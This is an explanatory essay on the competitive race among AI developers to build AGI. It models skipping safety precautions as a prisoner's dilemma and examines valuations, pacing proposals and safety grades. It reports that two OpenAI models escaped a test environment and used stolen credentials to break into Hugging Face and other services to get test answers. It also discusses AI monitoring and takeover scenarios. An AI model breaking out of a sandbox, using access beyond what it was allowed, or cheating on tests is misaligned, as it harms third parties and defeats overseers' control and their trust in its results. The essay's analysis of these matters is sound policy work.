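# The race to build artificial general intelligence first: rewards for developers that skip safety precautions

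## The problem: private rewards and shared danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, are trying to build it, and each wants to be first. The first to succeed can expect to keep much of the gain, but an accident caused by its haste could hurt anyone. So a company may benefit from skipping safety work even when this leaves the world as a whole worse off.

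Frontier developers, or developers for short, are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. A precaution is anything a developer spends time, computing power or money on to make its AI safer. A developer might test a model for longer, build safeguards against misuse, protect the model from theft, or wait.

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI means AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Google DeepMind requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Shane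 Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term, disagreed with both. He still puts the chance of even a "minimal" AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

The quarrel over the term AGI matters less to the race than one might expect. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts Brockman telling reporters that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Nobody awards a prize for reaching AGI first. A developer profits from having a better system than its rivals while such systems are worth a great deal, whatever anyone calls them.

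The problem arises from three facts. The first is that a developer earns more if it is ahead of its rivals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites the $30 trillion market that Anthropic has spoken of while preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer would earn some of its income even if a rival won, so the prize is only the part that depends on winning.

Precautions also take time. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of the files that contain it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A rival that cares less about alignment or security can use those weeks to train its own model.

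The harm can also fall on people who had no part in the decision. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. The damage was small, but the greater fear is of a catastrophe, meaning a failure or loss of control so severe that the developers' own rewards disappear along with much else. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That is one researcher's judgement,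 and nobody can measure the true figure.

Whether a reward for this kind of gamble is fair is a separate question from how the prospect of it affects what developers do. Fairness depends on what people deserve and what they may do to others without asking. A bonus that nobody foresaw, paid to a company that cut corners years ago and got lucky, might be thoroughly unjust, but it could not have made the company hurry. And even if everyone accepted a way of dividing the winnings as fair, each developer might still do better by hurrying.

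### Two developers and a prize of 100

An example with invented numbers shows how the reward affects behaviour. Developers A and B compete for a prize of 100. Each chooses once whether to take precautions or skip them, without knowing the other's choice.

If both are careful, no catastrophe happens and they are equally likely to win. Each expects 50, which is half a chance of 100.

Suppose only A skips the safety precautions. A is then faster and wins 70% of the time if no catastrophe comes first. But skipping the precautions also creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe, in which both developers get nothing. A therefore expects 0.95 × 0.70 × 100 = 66.5, and B expects 0.95 × 0.30 × 100 = 28.5.

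If both skip the precautions, neither is faster, so their chances are even again, and the danger rises to 10%. Each expects 0.90 × 0.50 × 100 = 45.

| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Only A skips | 5% | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| Only B skips | 5% | 28.5 | 66.5 |
| Both skip | 10% | 45 | 45 |

If B takes precautions, A expects 66.5 by skipping them and 50 by taking them. If B skips precautions, A expects 45 by skipping them and 28.5 by taking them. Skipping gains A 16.5 in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both skip, and each expects 45 instead of the 50 it would expect if both took precautions.

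Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual care is better for both developers but is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 16.5 by skipping precautions while the other stays careful. A situation with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Talking beforehand does not help much, because even if A promises to be careful and B believes it, B still does better by skipping precautions.

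The result does not depend on the exact figures. With the same danger, a developer benefits from skipping precautions once doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. Skipping also remains beneficial with the same gain in speed until each developer that skips adds almost 29 percentage points of danger.

The prisoner's dilemma depends on the assumption that a developer loses only its prize in a catastrophe. But a catastrophe would also harm the people who run these companies. If A counted it as a further loss of more than 330, over three times the prize, then 5 extra points of danger would outweigh the 16.5 it gains, and care would be its best choice whatever B did. *Against Racing to AGI*, which is mainly about powerful nations, argues that racing is more dangerous than its supporters suppose and that winning may not bring lasting dominance over the losers. Anyone who accepts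 both points will doubt that real developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and may think instead that they are misjudging their own interests.

### The people outside the race

The example has so far left out everyone else. Their stake is set here at 1,000, representing their lives, livelihoods and anything else they would lose in a catastrophe. If one developer skips precautions, these outsiders lose 50 in expectation. If both do, the outsiders lose 100, ten times what the two developers together lose by skipping precautions. The outsiders make no choices in the game, and neither developer counts their stake when deciding whether to take precautions.

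Economists call a cost of this kind an externality: it falls on people other than those whose choice produces it. The example makes it possible to trace where the danger goes. When A alone skips, it puts an extra 5% risk on everything at stake, which is the prize of 100 and the outsiders' 1,000. The expected damage is 55. Of this A bears 3.5, B bears 1.5 and the outsiders bear 50. A therefore feels about 6% of the danger that it creates, and the other 94% is the hazard externality. (B also loses 20 because A is now likelier to win, but that is a transfer from one competitor to another and destroys nothing.)

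The externality and the prisoner's dilemma are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. Suppose that precautions also cost each developer 6 in wages and computing power. Each developer then gets 44 if both take precautions and still gets 45 if both skip them. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers prefer the outcome in which both skip precautions. They would have no reason to sign an agreement to be careful, even though outsiders still lose 100.

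The example may understate the case for haste, because it assumes that outsiders gain nothing from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If skipping precautions brought such benefits forward enough to be worth more than 100 to outsiders, they would gain from the race on balance, though they would still have had no say in whether to take the risk.

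One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI, calls on teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Commenting on this principle in Conn (2017), *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that "the benefits of racing disproportionately go to you". He called cutting corners selfish because it makes harm to people in general more likely in order to make a private good more likely.

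Greene's charge fits the first developer to skip precautions very well, since A moves from 50 to 66.5 and leaves most of the danger to others. It fits the second developer less well. B, left behind at 28.5, skips precautions to get back to 45, and once both have skipped them, neither has gained from the race. Elon Musk gave this defensive reason in the same year, saying that if a competitor races and you do not, "they will crush you". Greene's charge still applies to B, which ignores the 50 that outsiders lose because of its haste. But a developer that would willingly take precautions if its rivals did can end up skipping them just as a greedy one would, so Greene was wrong to call the hope of disproportionate benefit the only reason to race.

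### What the companies were saying in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, many of the people leading AI development described the race in similar terms. In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Legg; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. They believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

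The signatories say they are turning to a government because every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". One signatory warned that pacing could work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

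These people's testimony is valuable because they know the pressure at first hand, but their companies also benefit from the belief that rivals leave them no choice. According to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording of the statement. When Amodei published his own call for a slower pace in September, Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. His example is the most awkward for the companies, because a developer worried only about falling behind should welcome audits that the law requires of every developer, at least if the law reached the rivals that mattered.

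Within a day of Amodei's essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, told the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies seem to see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars each, and that AI stocks had fallen that week.

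On 30 November Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become, so that cautious developers do not fall behind. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That pause and Anthropic's six-week delay do not fit the two-developer example, in which neither developer takes any precaution alone. Real developers choose how much care to take, and can sometimes accept a few weeks' delay on their own. They say they cannot slow down for longer unless their rivals do too.

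## How much the first developer stands to gain

In the two-developer example, the winner took the whole 100 and the loser got nothing, which economists call a winner-take-all market. In a winner-take-most market, the winner might get 70 and the loser 30. Each developer is then sure of at least 30, so the prize for winning is only the other 40. A smaller prize gives developers less reason to hurry, so how much they hurry could depend largely on which kind of market AGI would create.

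No one has built AGI yet, so the only evidence of how much the first developer would gain comes from the AI products that companies sell now. The rest is argument about how closely AGI would resemble those products.

### What the leading developers earn now

Anthropic has gained the most from the race so far. On 19 November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). During the day the share price rose enough to value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. It then fell back to close at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close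 17% above IPO price* (2026).

OpenAI is not far behind. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Its finance chief told staff that it would list its shares in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
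|---|---|---|
| Valuation, November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue | $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that rate | about $50 billion a year at the end of November |
| Operating result, third quarter | adjusted profit of 11% of revenue | loss of $13.5 billion |

The Anthropic results come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, and the OpenAI results come from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The two revenue figures are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, while the Anthropic figure here is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

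At these valuations, investors are paying about 22 times annual revenue for Anthropic and 25 times for OpenAI. They are mostly paying for future growth, some of which they presumably hope will come from AGI. Similar hopes underlie the $30 trillion that Anthropic has floated as its total addressable market, meaning everything that customers might conceivably spend on the kinds of things it could sell. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compares this figure with the enormous markets that other companies have described to investors. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market*, reports that Anthropic wanted the number to support a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure.

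Anthropic's current revenue is about 0.2% of $30 trillion. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software, according to an analyst's figure in Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, so software sales could not account for $30 trillion, which is twenty times as much. The estimate makes sense only if AI takes over much of the work people are now paid to do. Even then, $30 trillion is what all sellers together might earn. Rivals would take some of it, and innovators usually keep only a small share of the value they create.

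The two valuations could mean that investors expect the companies to share the market or that they expect one to take all of it, because a share price averages over possible futures. For example, investors might expect one company to end up worth $2.75 trillion and the other to end up worthless, and giving Anthropic a 55% chance of being the winner would produce the same two valuations.

### How a lead could grow

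Anthropic is counting on AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to design and train its own successors, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is only one part of research, so progress may not have grown as much. Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet build its successors unaided and that this outcome is not inevitable.

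In November, Anthropic amended its prospectus to warn that it might soon cross its own threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress, although it had concluded that no existing model had done so. It also admitted that it had once failed to notice in time that its research had sped up a great deal. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) mentions the suspicion that a prospectus is partly an advertisement.

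Even if the acceleration is real, it could increase a developer's lead in work done without increasing its lead in time. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B and builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, A does work that would previously have taken a year. B does six months' worth and reaches the point where A began. A's lead has grown from six months of work to twelve. But B now has a model that doubles its own speed, so it can do those twelve months of work in six and is still six months behind A.

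Faster research makes each month of a lead worth more without lengthening the lead. To extend its lead, A has to use its better model to get something that B cannot get by waiting.

Computing power is the most likely source of a lasting advantage for the first developer. A better model brings in revenue, which buys chips that help train the next model. According to Fried, Anthropic has made $637 billion of computing commitments, more than nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts the total closer to $800 billion. Few companies could get suppliers to sign contracts this large.

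Much of the money goes to Anthropic's competitors, though. Its payments to SpaceX, Musk's company, which also develops AI, may reach $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which collect a fee. All three are also its investors, suppliers and rivals. Google can buy chips with its advertising profits regardless of how its models rank. Many of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments for years, so if it lost its lead, it might have to pay for computers that its customers no longer wanted.

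A lead could also last longer if customers found it difficult to leave. A business that has connected its software to one model and trained its staff to use it has some reason to stay. So far, there is little evidence that this makes a lead last. Many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and commit to no more than a year, and five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists the fact that customers may not stay loyal as one argument against buying Anthropic's shares.

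A popular product also gives its maker data on what people ask for and where the model fails. And success attracts talent. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors are offering top engineers salaries of eight or nine figures, which only very rich companies can afford. But engineers can take what they know elsewhere, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic, which has now overtaken OpenAI.

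### What wears a lead away

OpenAI's history counts against first-mover advantage, the benefit of entering a market before anyone else. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, but by August 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI on revenue. Neither Google, which invented the design, nor OpenAI, which first made it popular, was earning the most from it. Developers now keep more of their methods secret, which slows this kind of copying.

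They can also copy a rival by using its product. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers breaking its rules. Some outside experts quoted by Fried believe that much of this was distillation, which would mean that rivals were paying Anthropic for help in catching up.

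The lead in AI model rankings changed hands at least twice between 27 October and 17 November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines results from a set of tests into one index, had ranked Anthropic first among developers and Google seventh on 4 September. By the end of that month, Google had drawn level with OpenAI's best model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On 27 October Anthropic led with 58 points to OpenAI's 57, and a day later Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

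Anthropic held first place on three of those four dates, so one could also call its lead fairly durable, but the lead is narrow and depends on what one measures. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index in October, five companies each had a model that came first in at least one of its nine tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on the kinds of work where they think AI is most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

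Customers have little need to pay for the best model. On the October index, an OpenAI model scored within four points of the leader at about an eighth of the cost per task. OpenAI has cut some prices to compete with Anthropic and others, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026). Google launched its new models at half price. Such price cuts transfer part of the winner's gain to its customers.

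Sales do not follow the rankings very closely either. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, largely because GPT-6.2 had a disappointing debut. Yet that model came first in one comparison and second in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Open-weight models also limit what a leader can charge. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without paying its developer. The strongest contender in October was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had not yet released the weights. It scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader. The best models whose weights had been released, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.AI, scored 32, which was 26 points behind.

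Artificial Analysis does not convert these gaps into months, but OpenAI's progress can be used to estimate them. Its best model gained 5 points between early September and mid-November, or about 2 points a month. At that rate, Moonshot was around six months behind the leader, and the models that anyone could download were a little over a year behind. This estimate is crude because points may be harder to gain at one end of the scale than at the other, and because Anthropic gained points much faster, adding 7 in three weeks. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model trailed by only 3 points. The new version relies more heavily on questions that developers cannot see in advance, so part of the gap may have already existed without being measured.

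Antitrust law could also limit a winner, but slowly. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product but forbids it from keeping one by shutting out rivals. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020 and won a ruling in 2024, a delay that could be too long if a six-month lead is enough to decide the race.

The market for today's AI products is better described as winner-take-most than winner-take-all, and even winner-take-most may overstate the leader's advantage. OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled from $500 billion in October 2025, even though the company has lost first place in revenue.

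### Whether AGI would be different

Some people think the first AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no rival could catch up or resist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will give whoever has it "a decisive economic and military advantage". He was writing about the United States and China, but a version of the argument applies to companies.

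In one scenario, a developer automates its research before its rivals do, and a six-month lead comes to equal several years' worth of progress. The developer keeps its best system to itself and uses it to break into rivals' computers, invent weapons or take over whole industries. By the time the others have an equally good system, they no longer have the means to compete.

Secrecy matters in this scenario because most of what shrinks a lead today depends on products being on sale. Rivals have to query a model to distill it, and customers have to be offered a model before they can compare it with others. The close rankings of 2026 and customers' readiness to switch are therefore weaker evidence against a decisive advantage than they seem, since they come from a market in which developers sell most of what they build. But a developer that sold nothing would need another way to pay for its chips,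 and thieves or departing employees might still take its secrets.

*Against Racing to AGI* doubts the last step, that the winner of the race would dominate the losers, and there are good reasons to agree. A system that can design a better chip or weapon in an afternoon still needs a factory to make it, and building factories takes time. States with nuclear weapons would keep them after losing the race. They might threaten to use them if they saw a rival about to become unbeatable, and the paper lists nuclear instability among the dangers of racing.

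Unlike a state, a company has no army and operates under a government that can tax it, regulate it or take it over. If its AI offered military dominance, that government would be unlikely to let shareholders decide how to use it. The developer's reward could therefore be far smaller than the power AGI confers. The developer would also have to control the system to benefit from it. Otherwise, the AI would hold the advantage, and the developer would be among those who lost out.

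These objections make a decisive advantage less likely but don't rule it out, and even a small chance of one may be enough to drive the race. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of an ordinary market with a prize of 40, but sees a 5% chance that the winner will get a prize worth 2,000 and the loser will get nothing. The ordinary market adds 38 to the expected prize and the unlikely outcome adds 100, so a developer that reasoned this way would care more about the unlikely outcome.

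## What a developer gains and loses by skipping precautions

In the two-developer example, skipping precautions raised a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Nobody has measured this effect for a real company, and it would vary by precaution. Some precautions take months, while others use a little computing power and hardly slow a developer.

### What each precaution costs

For a developer, the main drawback of testing before release is delay. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for signs that a model does things its developer did not intend. Many tests run automatically, but some problems take longer to show up, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together. For this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory testing period before a developer may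 use a new model, even internally. The period would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90, and training could continue in the meantime.

Outside evaluation takes little time or computing power, but it lets outsiders see a company's secrets. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators much the same access as its employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

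Safeguards and monitoring use computing power for as long as a model is running. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. Whether the extra computing slows the work depends on how many spare chips a developer has. A ten-week training run would take twelve weeks if the developer had no spare chips, but would still take ten if it had plenty.

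Security takes engineers away from other work and makes research more awkward. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, as saying that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". But security also protects a developer's model from theft by rivals, so the developer has a selfish reason to pay for at least some of it.

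Safety research needs staff and computing power that could have gone into making models more capable, but it does not have to slow a developer down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If the developer takes extra computing power for safety from customers, it loses sales but still reaches each level of capability on the same date. If it takes that power from capability research, its later models are delayed.

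In Gan's main calculation, taking computing power for safety research from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody knows. Gan also treats the developer's computing power as already committed, whereas a real developer buys chips with its revenue, so losing customers would eventually limit what it could buy. Still, a developer that is afraid of falling behind could give up sales to do a good deal more safety research and keep its place in the race.

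### How much time a delay costs

The most direct precaution is delay. Under a waiting period, a developer may not use a new model to develop stronger ones for a set time after building it. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

In December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much these measures would slow AI development (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much the measures would delay superintelligence.

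| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model puts off dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. It seems odd that a six-week delay would put them off by so much less than a two-week one.

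The main reason is that every new model has its own waiting period. Suppose a developer needs eight months to build a model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. Without any waiting, the next three models take four months, two months and one month. With a two-month waiting period, research continues during the wait, but only at the speed the older model allows, so the next three models take five, three and two months. Each wait delays the developer by one month instead of two, and after three models it is three months behind. This is also why the later milestones in the table are delayed more than the earlier ones.

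Anthropic's six-week delay happens once and holds up only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. During the delay, researchers can improve their methods and train existing models further. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits on pretraining and lists progress outside pretraining as one of the problems with his proposal.

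Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, where one reader asks whether Anthropic might have reached a point where it would have spent the time on other kinds of training anyway. If the delay is genuine, Amodei and Lifland could still both be right, because Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will arrive, while Amodei is thinking about Anthropic's position against its rivals. If a new model comes out six weeks late, a competitor may have the best model on the market for those six weeks, even though the research behind both models has hardly slowed.

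To slow down a lot, a developer would have to do something more drastic. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. As an illustration, they suggest that a developer today might use 64% of its computing power for capability research.

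All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's are the middle values of wide ranges, and he assumes that the longer waiting period covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. The AI Futures Project also wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it can be expected to find Amodei's measures too weak.

A rough calculation helps explain why developers will accept weeks of delay on their own but not months. Suppose developers A and B expect to finish on the same day, each with a standard deviation of six months. If A drops a precaution that would delay it by two weeks, its chance of finishing first rises from 50% to about 52%. If the precaution would delay it by two months, dropping it raises the chance to about 59%. Suppose also that there is no danger if both keep the precaution. A developer that cares only about the prize should then keep the two-week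 precaution if dropping it would create more than about a 4% chance of catastrophe. For the two-month precaution, the threshold is about 16%.

On the same assumptions, a 70% chance of winning requires a head start of about four and a half months. So the developer that skips precautions in the original example must be skipping several at once, or a few very slow ones.

### Precautions that developers have cut

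Developers can easily shorten testing because outsiders rarely know how long it took. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the amount of testing may have fallen less than the time spent on it.

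Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report the next month, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Without a report, outsiders cannot check whether a developer ran safety tests, though it may have done so.

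The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

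The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI and publishes the ratings partly to put pressure on companies' reputations. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Three companies failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral, which came last. The grades use evidence up to 3 June, so they do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in.

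On the whole, companies with bad safety grades aren't gaining ground, though one might expect them to if skipping precautions gave them an advantage. Anthropic has the best grade, and by August 2026 it had also passed OpenAI in revenue. The three companies with the best grades were also the three that competed for first place in the autumn's model rankings. DeepSeek, which received a failing grade, was far behind them.

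This is very weak evidence that being careful helps a company succeed. Success may instead lead to better grades, since a rich company can afford safety staff and long reports. DeepSeek has trouble getting advanced chips because of American export controls, which have nothing to do with how careful it is. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, and eWeek warns that they do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. The best grade is a C+, so the comparison includes no company that the experts would call careful.

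Changes over time do not help much either. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. But xAI's earlier rank was not a sign of care, since *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed it among the companies with some of the worst grades possible. Anthropic had its most successful year after weakening its pledge to pause, which could just as easily be used to argue that loosening precautions benefits a developer.

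The ideal comparison would be between a careful company and the same company had it been less careful. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders have no good way to check how much it gave up.

### Whether carelessness is bad for business

Some people think a careless developer will lose customers, employees and investors. Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "race to the top". He is promoting his own company, but developers pay top engineers enormous salaries, so they would plausibly also change a policy to attract them.

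Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's caution. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when it announced the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors who believed the delay would make Anthropic lose the race would presumably have sold. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may just have agreed with Lifland that the delay would hardly slow anything down.

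Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A business doesn't want a model that leaks its data or deletes its files, so a developer can charge for preventing these things. But customers have little reason to pay a developer to reduce the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because each customer gets only a tiny share of the benefit and gets the same share by buying from someone else. Even safety that protects the buyer can be hard to sell. In the 1950s Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, and only about 2% of its customers bought them.

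The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what a visible failure costs. Before the incident, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called checking records of what AI agents do "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI later found that its models had broken into four other services. The investigation used 3 million hours of chip time, which experts told Forlini was worth between $4 million and $15 million.

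OpenAI also lost time by pausing part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The incident was one cause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a critical cybersecurity risk, and that its own policy required a pause in that case. Anthropic, which had found three similar incidents involving its own models, said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

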